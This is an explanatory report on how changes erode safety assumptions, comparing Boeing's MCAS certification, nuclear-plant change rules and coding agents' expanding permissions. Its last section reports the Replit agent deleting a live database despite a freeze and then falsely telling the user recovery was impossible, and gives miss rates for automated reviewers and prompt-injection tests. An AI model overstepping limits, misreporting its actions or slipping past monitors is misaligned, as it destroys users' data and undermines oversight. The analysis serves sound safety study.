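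Boeing also carried over its assumptions about how pilots would respond to a false sensor reading, without formally validating them for the MAX. The panel concluded that MCAS had made those assumptions invalid in some conditions. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous model, but some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

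FAA guidance made it easy to underestimate a software change. A manufacturer needs a new certificate if a change is "substantial", but the guidance on that term focused on large structural changes and did not count new software or a new role for the crew. The rule did not clearly define its key terms, including "affect", and FAA officials gave the panel different opinions on how to apply it.

According to the panel, the rule's designers had intended a top-down approach, which assumes that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Boeing instead worked from the bottom up, presenting each change separately and showing that it met particular regulations. A review done this way leaves out any interaction that nobody thinks of. The top-down approach would have required Boeing to explain why the sensors did not matter to MCAS.

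It is less clear that applying for a new certificate would have prevented the crashes. The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed about this, and reports that the experts consistently said a new certificate would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. Their view has some merit, because MCAS was itself a change and so was already open to review. But a new certificate would also have required Boeing to certify the unchanged parts again, including the sensors. Many of those interviewed worked for Boeing, which had chosen to amend the existing certificate, or for the FAA, which had approved the amendment, and they were answering a hypothetical question.

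The Special Committee defended amended certificates but reached a similar conclusion about cumulative change. It wanted the FAA to require a review of how a changed item interacts with the rest of the system and how several changes over time affect the crew's ability to manage the flight. It also warned that assumptions from an older system may need validating again after the system has been adapted repeatedly.

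### Safety documents that described an earlier MCAS

Boeing based its analysis of single and multiple failures on Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which had values only for high speeds, as on the military tanker. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. But Boeing did not update the system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software.

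When Boeing reviewed the hazard classes after the expansion, it still treated high-speed flight as the critical case and saw no need to revise the assessment. The FAA relied on the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to understand the design, but Boeing did not update them, so they did not describe the low-speed extension.

A second shortcut hid the danger of a faulty sensor. In its analysis of multiple failures, Boeing examined only the worst case for the angle-of-attack system, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already rated this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a false reading from one sensor far more dangerous, and that is much more likely than both failures together. Nobody saw the change because the analysis covered only the double failure. The panel recommended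 that the FAA stop accepting analysis of one worst case in place of all the others.

The FAA was also poorly placed to notice the gap. It received a summary of the hazard assessment only when the aircraft was about to begin official FAA flight tests, too late to influence the design of MCAS. The details, including important assumptions, were in internal Boeing documents called coordination sheets. Boeing kept these separate from its system requirements database, and the panel saw no obvious process for checking that assumptions remained valid as the design developed.

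The description of MCAS was spread over several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. The panel concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned key details from these documents, including which signals MCAS used and the limits of its authority.

The panel recommended that manufacturers point out any change in a system's function as early as possible, whatever the system's preliminary hazard class. MCAS's preliminary class dated from the version with less authority. The panel also wanted the FAA to reexamine every hazard classed as major where safety depended mainly on the crew's response, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

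### Who at the FAA knew about the change

FAA test pilots learned in summer 2016 that MCAS had become more powerful, according to Gates (2021) in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. But Courthouse News reports that, in the Inspector General's 2020 timeline, key certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training said they were unaware of the change. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

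Boeing told the FAA about MCAS from the start, but in the earliest meetings it presented the system "briefly with limited details", according to a timeline quoted in The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. FAA officials concentrated on areas they considered high risk, such as the larger engines and the landing gear. Flight testing did not give the FAA a complete picture either. Some of the final flight-control tests in late 2016 still used the older, weaker MCAS because Boeing was continuing to update it, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

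Shortly after the change to MCAS, the FAA approved Boeing's request to leave the system out of pilots' manuals and training material. The official who approved this told investigators that nobody had mentioned the new version, Insurance Journal (2020) reports. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the board that sets training requirements therefore could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn about MCAS.

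The Transportation Department accepted part of this criticism. It attributed the problem to poor communication between the FAA and Boeing and to an incomplete understanding of the changes to MCAS, as reported in The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*. Boeing's statement that it told the FAA about the wider operating range can also be true. The test pilots knew what MCAS could do, but the certification engineers were responsible for deciding whether its hazard class was still right.

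The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists would probably have asked for an issue paper if they had known the details of MCAS. An issue paper is a formal document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle an unusual question. MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, to change how the control column felt rather than to trim the aircraft. The panel thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because Boeing's tanker already had a version of it. The panel disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways.

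### How the FAA came to delegate the MCAS documents

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA at first kept the system safety documents related to MCAS for its own review and later delegated them to Boeing. The Special Committee describes the same decision more favourably, saying the FAA delegated certification of the flight controls only after several years of design review and discussion.

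The design changed during those years, which weakens that defence. The Special Committee itself says that information Boeing provided early in the project, when MCAS still had its original, smaller authority, played a key role in deciding which plans the FAA would oversee directly. The FAA's confidence in Boeing grew over time, as its procedures allow, but confidence in a company's engineers is a poor measure of how much their design has changed since the FAA first examined it.

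The panel could not tell how the FAA's Boeing office chose which items its staff would examine. It recommended that the FAA use objective criteria to decide when to be directly involved, applying them at the start and again whenever the design changed. According to Gates's account of the 2021 audit, the FAA also relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes were significant. A company can honestly underestimate the significance of its own changes, and Boeing also had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor addition.

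Staffing made close review difficult. The FAA's Boeing office had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. The Special Committee counted 1,004 engineering representatives, or about 42 for each FAA engineer. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some were new to the work. FAA engineers had to both review the items the agency had retained and supervise Boeing's unit. In 2021 the Inspector General found that the engineers still struggled to balance the two jobs, and that the FAA had not yet begun to direct its oversight according to risk.

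The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible but hard to prove. FAA test pilots knew about the new version of MCAS, but no reassessment followed, so more FAA staff would have helped only if some of them had been responsible for questioning the hazard classification and had the documents to do so.

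### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

Delegation depends on company employees being willing to act against their employer's immediate interests. The House investigators found that Boeing's authorized representatives, the members of its unit, did not pass on safety concerns about the MAX to the FAA because nothing required them to. The investigators also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

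The survey measured perceptions and does not show that pressure changed any particular approval. But its results are consistent with other evidence. The FAA's Boeing office had interviewed representatives and formally required Boeing to correct a problem with undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also reported signs of such pressure, possibly caused by conflicting priorities.

Boeing's procedures made it harder to raise a doubt informally. A representative with a question first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit. Company guidelines allowed representatives to contact FAA engineers directly only on technical matters, to understand a documented FAA method. They then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The panel thought these requirements could discourage people from speaking freely.

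The 2021 audit concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure enough independence. In some cases, the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to Aviacionaldia's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021). Such an engineer may know the design better than anyone else but is also likely to share the assumptions behind it, which would be a problem even without pressure from managers.

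The Special Committee rejected the term "self-certification" for delegation. It pointed out that representatives are legally distinct from their employer when they act for the FAA, that companies must protect them from conflicting duties, and that they can report problems anonymously. It acknowledged that commercial priorities could still conflict with safety, and asked the FAA and industry to address concerns about pressure. However, the committee mainly described how the safeguards were supposed to work, while the survey recorded what representatives said they had experienced.

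### The case for keeping delegation

The Special Committee considered delegation appropriate and effective. It counted about 7,500 designees across the industry and about 1,340 staff in the FAA's aircraft certification service. It argued that the FAA could not keep up with new designs without designees, including designs that improve safety. Engineers in industry also tend to know new technology better than regulators who have been away from it for years. Canada and Europe also use forms of delegation.

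Congress had questioned delegated certification long before the MAX. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks said it appeared that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The NTSB's chairman replied that the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, not from delegation itself.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review took much the same position in 2019, holding that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved and supervises it well. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

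The House investigators called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and blamed regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. They argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The Special Committee also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, but it emphasised the safety record. Deaths on US air carriers had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019.

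That record is a good reason to be cautious about dismantling the system, but it is weak evidence about delegation in particular. It also reflects pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and better technology, and neither MAX crash involved a US airline. On the other hand, two crashes of one model are not enough to show that delegation generally fails. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that the FAA could delegate the review of a system and then fail to notice that the system had changed.

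### What has changed since the reviews

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires makers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any later design change that would materially alter what they reported. The act also requires the FAA to set several milestones during certification at which it assesses whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. If these requirements had existed in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the expansion of MCAS, and the FAA would have had a set point at which to consider it.

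The act also changed delegation by requiring the FAA to approve new members of a manufacturer's unit and barring company managers from interfering with their work. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members, for example through decisions on pay.

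The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, and for another three in 2025. It has also limited Boeing's authority to give each aircraft final approval before delivery. The FAA took over this task for the MAX in 2019 and let Boeing resume part of it in September 2025. These limits help the agency catch manufacturing defects, but they would not reveal an outdated hazard assessment. Even in manufacturing, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA's processes were not effective.

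In August 2024 the FAA updated its system safety rule for large airliners. An advisory group had recommended the changes in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that the delay let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance". The new rule sets more consistent criteria for assessing failures across an aircraft's systems, and it limits the risk from hidden faults that leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. Whether a manufacturer must apply the new criteria to an older system still depends on the Changed Product Rule.

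The FAA has been slower to revise that rule. The first of 14 recommendations in the Inspector General's 2021 audit was to update it to deal with new technology and exceptions. In late June 2026, the Inspector General still listed only that recommendation and one other as open. The other concerned the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will operate an aircraft and what training they need.

The FAA set up an advisory committee on the changed product rule in April 2024, more than three years after the act. In spring 2026 it extended the committee's work so that members could consider whether new regulations were necessary. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (2026) shows that members were still voting on proposals that summer. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists no proposed regulations on changed products dated from 6 July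 to 14 September 2026. The rule still covers only a change and the areas it affects. Boeing and the FAA left the MAX's angle-of-attack sensors out of the review under that wording.

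## Nuclear plants: a written test for every change

Companies that run nuclear plants in the United States change them constantly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, does not have the staff to review every change in advance. Its regulation 10 CFR 50.59 therefore lets operators make some changes without asking. The regulation lists the effects that make NRC approval necessary, whereas aviation's changed-product rule depends heavily on whether a change is significant. Operators must check each change against the NRC's list and record their reasoning in writing.

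### From screening to the eight questions

The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which the operator submits when it applies for a licence and later updates. In it, the operator describes the plant and shows that its equipment will do its job in the accidents considered. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current text of the rule, covers the equipment in the report, the performance it must achieve and the calculations that show it will. It also covers procedures, including how quickly the operator assumes control-room staff will act. An assumption like Boeing's four seconds for a pilot to respond would therefore be part of the baseline.

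The operator first screens the proposed change to decide whether it needs a full evaluation. A change needs one if it adversely affects a function the design must perform, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000) endorses the guidelines that operators follow, which were written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association. Under these guidelines, a change to a part not described in the safety report can still need an evaluation, because it may harm a function that the report covers.

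In the full evaluation, the operator answers eight questions. Would the change:

1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse?
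5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover?
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report used to establish the plant's safety?

Under the last question, an operator may adjust part of a method if the results are essentially the same or more cautious. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

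If any answer is yes, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. It also needs one for any change to the technical specifications, the operating requirements written into the licence. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), senior NRC managers, explain in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* that the NRC announces an amendment request, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and the agency's staff publish their reasons for approving or refusing the request.

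If every answer is no, the operator can go ahead, but it must write down why no amendment was necessary. It keeps its records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and its records of procedures and tests for five years. At least every 24 months it sends the NRC a short description of each change with a summary of the evaluation.

The operator therefore applies the test to its own work, and the NRC usually learns the details afterwards. NRC inspectors examine only a sample of the evaluations. The test in 10 CFR 50.59 determines only whether the NRC must approve a change before the operator makes it, not whether the design is sound. The operator is supposed to have verified the design already, under separate rules on design control.

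### The steam generators at San Onofre

Southern California Edison ran two reactors at the San Onofre nuclear plant. In each reactor's steam generators, hot radioactive water flowed through thousands of thin tubes and boiled the clean water around them into steam, which drove a turbine. The tube walls kept the radioactive water in.

In 2004 Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four replacements. They did the same job as the old generators but differed in design. Each had 377 more tubes, with U-shaped bends where the old tubes had square ones, according to the NRC inspection team's report, *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012). Unit 2 returned to power with its new generators in April 2010 and Unit 3 in February 2011.

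In its screening, Edison found that the new generators did not adversely affect any design function described in the safety report. It sent only three changes in calculation methods to the full evaluation and concluded that none needed NRC approval. Edison did obtain amendments for related changes to the technical specifications, such as the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation for Unit 2 in 2009 and raised no objections.

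A tube in Unit 3 began to leak on 31 January 2012, after less than a year of operation, and Edison shut the reactor down. It estimated that a member of the public could have received 0.00005 millirem of radiation, a two-millionth of the annual limit. The damage inside was far more serious, as more than 100 tubes had worn against each other and eight failed pressure tests. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling, and Edison later found similar wear on two of its tubes.

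The inspectors traced the wear to vibration. Around the bends, the mixture of steam and water moved faster and contained more steam than Mitsubishi had predicted, and the bars meant to steady the tubes did not press on them firmly enough. Mitsubishi's computer model of the flow contained errors, so the design lacked the margin to prevent the vibration.

Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days before inspecting its tubes again. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's review of the restart amounted to a licence amendment proceeding, which would have given the public a chance to ask for a hearing. The board reasoned in part, as quoted in Atomic Insights' *FOE's manipulative legal strategy for closing nuclear reactors*, that running the generators this way would be a test or experiment that met the eighth criterion. On 7 June, before the NRC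 had decided on the restart, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. The NRC's commissioners later vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made it moot.

### What the NRC and its inspector general concluded

The NRC's position is that Edison did not need an amendment to install the generators. The 2012 inspection team found that Edison had reviewed the major design changes as the rule required. The agency reached the same conclusion in October 2015 in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, which answered a petition from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that argued Edison had broken the rule.

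The agency did find one minor violation. Edison had replaced one computer program for calculating stresses, ANSYS, with another, ABAQUS. It treated this as an adjustment to the existing method because the two programs' results were within 1% of each other on sample problems. But ABAQUS was a different method, so Edison should have shown that the NRC had approved it for this use. Edison later showed this, so the violation was a documentation error and the change didn't need an amendment. The NRC treated Edison's failure to verify the generators' design as more serious, classing it under the design control rules as a violation of low to moderate safety significance for Unit 3.

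The NRC's conclusion depended partly on what the safety report left out. The report described the old generators' overall thermal performance and the codes their builders followed, but not how the generators relied on features such as tube shape. It also did not describe the program used to model the flow when they were designed. NRC inspectors therefore found that Mitsubishi had not changed a method in the report when it used its own program, whose errors led to the damage. They added that the rule does not require an operator to assume that a new design is deficient.

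In *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), the NRC's inspector general investigated whether Edison had needed an amendment and whether reviewing one could have exposed the problem. The investigators found that the 2009 inspectors had missed opportunities to identify weaknesses in Edison's paperwork. The screening omitted changes to at least 14 calculation methods in one section of the safety report. According to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*, the investigators saw "no assurance" that the NRC had reached the right conclusion in 2009.

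The interviews help explain how this happened. The inspector who reviewed the generators said he had taken the job right out of college and that this was about his second inspection of this kind, according to extracts in the blog post *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014). NRC guidance allotted 350 hours to inspecting a steam generator replacement, of which only about 60 went to the design, including the 10 CFR 50.59 review.

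NRC specialists later read the documents and found a more basic fault. Edison had redone some of its safety analyses to show that the new generators still met their requirements. Under the industry guidelines, a change that needs such reanalysis counts as adverse and requires a full evaluation. The specialists thought that in some cases Edison had used the favourable results to justify skipping that evaluation.

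Former NRC officials disagreed about whether an amendment would have made a difference. A former regional administrator called the generators, in hindsight, "basically unlicensable". He said reviewers would have questioned a design that accepted up to 95% steam by volume when no other plant exceeded 90%. A former director of the NRC's reactor office replied that the rule was never meant to stop a company from buying bad equipment, and that about 53 plants had replaced steam generators under it without problems.

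Someone with experience of other plants could have recognized the 95% figure as a specific warning, though it is easier to pick out after the tubes have failed. The record of the other plants suggests that seriously flawed generators are rare. It is weaker evidence that operators screen changes well, because poor screening does no visible harm if the equipment is good.

In response to the 2012 inspection, Edison pointed out that the NRC had found its design changes properly reviewed and common in replacement generators, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. Friends of the Earth alleged that Edison knew about defects when it did its evaluations. A separate NRC investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had wilfully given inspectors incomplete or inaccurate information about the replacement.

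In their 2015 review, Dapas and colleagues kept the rule unchanged and recommended more training and clearer guidance. They considered the faults in Edison's evaluation tangential to the cause of the leak, because nobody had recognised the design error and so Edison could not have considered it in its answers. This is a fair account of what Edison could have written in 2009, but an amendment would have put the design in front of people who had not helped to create it. The error at San Onofre was in an analysis that both Mitsubishi and Edison had accepted.

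### What the rule would add, and where it can fail

The rule gives everyone the same document to measure a change against. But while studying San Onofre, NRC staff noticed a sentence in the industry guidelines that an operator could read as permission to compare a revised calculation method with its previous revision instead of with the method in the safety report. An operator that did this repeatedly could move far from the approved method without ever finding a large difference. The staff planned to withdraw the NRC's endorsement of that sentence.

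Even so, the baseline moves, because each new evaluation starts from a safety report that is treated as already including the changes the operator has evaluated since the last update. Small increases in risk could therefore accumulate. The rule does not put a number on "minimal", but if it allowed a 5% increase in the frequency of an accident, ten such changes in a row would raise that frequency by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Some criteria, such as the fixed limits on the barriers in the seventh question, are less exposed to this.

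The questions also apply to changes of any size. This would have helped with MCAS, which Boeing presented as an addition to an existing system. Under a rule like this one, Boeing would have had to state in writing whether a false activation could now have a different result from any it had analysed. After the 2016 expansion, it would have been hard to defend answering "no". If Boeing had answered "yes", the change would have gone to the FAA automatically, regardless of how important either of them thought it was.

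The process depends on the screening, because an operator doesn't answer the eight questions for a change it screens out. A new part that does the same job as the old one is easy to treat as "like for like". Edison's generators had the same function as the ones they replaced, but their tubes behaved differently, and the safety report contained little about this behavior. The operator decides that a replacement is equivalent at the start, when it has done the least testing. The former regional administrator suggested requiring an amendment for any major component of the reactor's cooling system, which would take that decision away from the operator.

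The NRC is considering giving operators more freedom. In July 2026 it proposed letting them use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is no more than minimal, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). Operators with an acceptable programme for validating their models could also change some methods without the NRC review now required. Risk figures could make "minimal" less a matter of opinion, which inspectors had asked for after San Onofre. But the answer would also depend more on the operator's own models, and a faulty model caused the trouble at San Onofre. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC completed a different rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order.

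A similar test could work for the coding assistant that begins by reading issues in one repository. At first, its worst malfunction is a bad summary. Once it can write code, it can also delete or corrupt a product, so under the sixth question alone the team would have to send the change to someone outside the team. Giving the assistant a token for all repositories is a change that's easier to miss. If the original assessment described the assistant's task but not its credentials, a team could swap in the broader token, note that the task was the same, and never get to the questions.

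## Coding agents: how users widen permissions over time

Coding agents write, run and test software, often on the programmer's own computer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the coding tool Cursor all have settings for how much the agent may do without a person's approval. A programmer can give a coding agent more authority by pressing Shift+Tab, and nobody has to record why that is safe, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant must write down why a change needs no outside approval.

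### From approving each action to unrestricted access

According to Anthropic's product documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Modes with wider permissions remove some or nearly all of these stops.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the internet. An approval policy sets when the agent must ask a person before acting.

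| Step | Claude Code | Codex | What the earlier safety argument loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Manual mode | Read-only sandbox, with requests for anything more | Nothing, if the person reads each request |
| Routine work runs automatically | Accept-edits mode: edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | Standard preset: edits files and runs commands inside the sandbox | A person's check before each change. Safety now depends on the folder limit and on being able to undo mistakes |
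| A second model reviews risky actions | Auto mode | Auto-review | A person's judgement of those actions. Safety now depends on the reviewer's error rate |
| Unrestricted | Bypass mode | Full access | Almost every check before an action and, in Codex, the sandbox too |

A sandbox works like the original 0.6° limit on MCAS, because it restricts the damage no matter how slowly a person reacts. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex feature of that name keeps the sandbox and changes only who reviews requests to go beyond it. Claude Code's bypass mode has no such limit built in. Anthropic tells users to run it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage, but users have to set up that isolation themselves.

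People can also widen an agent's authority without changing its mode, by saving a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking for approval. A rule that allows Python lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. The user has approved only one tool, but the agent may now have access to almost everything the user's account can reach.

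### Who widens the setting

Users take many of the steps that widen an agent's permissions themselves, often in the middle of other work. When Claude Code prompts the user to approve a command, one option approves it and switches the whole session to auto mode. A user deciding on a single command can therefore hand over most later decisions with the same keystroke.

Employers can disable auto mode or bypass mode in Claude Code for all their staff. Codex has similar controls, which OpenAI uses to keep its own staff's agents inside the sandbox. Employers can also widen permissions for everyone, as Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

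Vendors can change the default. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, as it had announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later versions extended this to every plan and cloud provider, except for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Cursor has also made automated review the default for new users.

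People who had already chosen a default kept it, although Anthropic asked some of them whether they wanted to switch. For everyone else, a software update gave the agent more autonomy. If a company had written in its safety assessment that a person approves every command, the update could make that false without anyone at the company changing a setting. Anthropic promised to email the administrators of large customers beforehand, but a company will reassess the hazards in response only if someone there is responsible for acting on the email.

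### How settings change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence that people widen permissions over time. The researchers studied Claude Code sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

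Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People were evidently watching, but none of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous. Interrupting also works only while an action is in progress, and a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reads it.

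Some of the rise in automatic approval may have other causes. Cautious users may have stopped using the product before they reached 750 sessions, which would raise the share even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have been setting up the product to suit their preferences. In either case, an assessment based on new users' behavior would poorly describe the heaviest users.

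The longest periods of unsupervised work grew too. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the increase was steady across model releases, Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Growing trust and more ambitious tasks may have contributed.

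The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These estimates came from a model that sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats them as upper limits.

Newer figures show that broad permissions have become common. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

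Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI report similar rules in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). A sizable minority of Codex users inside the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

### How often automated reviewers are wrong

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and make most edits in the project folder without review. A second model, the classifier, checks most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

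Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an early version that checked actions in two stages. The first, a quick check, missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had asked for, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic added a slower second check of everything the first had flagged, which reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions, much as users do when they change modes.

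| Test of the automated reviewer | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real actions beyond what staff had asked for | 17% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: artificial attacks by the testing company Apollo Research, after fixes | 7% |
| Codex: artificial cases of going beyond the request | 9.7% |
| Codex: artificial attacks using planted instructions | 0.7% |

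The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% figure comes from real behaviour, but from only 52 cases, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also ran on an older model than the current default, so the figure may no longer apply. The 0.7% for Codex covers three types of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although they considered many of the additional cases not serious enough to block.

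In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier extended that approval to the new one. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

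Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how much human review disappears when Auto-review replaces manual mode. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and are not reviewed. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approves 713 of them and rejects seven, and in four of those seven cases the agent finds a safer way to continue. The user sees three requests instead of 720. The researchers warn that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

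Cursor publishes less about errors. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They do not report how many dangerous actions the classifier misses. A low interruption rate shows that the product is convenient but does not show that it is safe, because a classifier that approved every action would interrupt users even less often.

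Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions, using 720 attack attempts. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, though OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode, so most of their protection in this test came from the models themselves.

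### Replit: an instruction that did not limit access

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

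Lemkin's freeze withdrew the agent's permission to make changes, but it was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database. SaaStr considers this direct access the biggest problem. Lemkin had not realised that the version of the app he was working on shared a database with the one in use.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. It also attributed the deletion to panic after its queries returned no results. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about the recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself on 20 July and called it unacceptable, according to NDTV.

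Replit began separating development databases, used for building and testing, from production databases, which hold live data, and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that the separation made the development database the default. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to that database and, for most apps, lets the agent read live data only through a copy it can't change. These limits protect live data even if the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching.

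Users can still undo the separation between development and production databases that Replit introduced after the deletion. In a thread on Replit's forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one person found the separation "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, or having the agent write a script to copy development data into production. Either method could weaken the separation, though one thread doesn't show how common these workarounds are.

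A coding agent's access to a database is fairly harmless while the app contains only test data. It becomes dangerous when the app goes live, even if nobody grants the agent new permissions. A team that reassesses hazards only when it grants new permissions would miss this, so it also needs to reassess when the data behind an existing permission changes.

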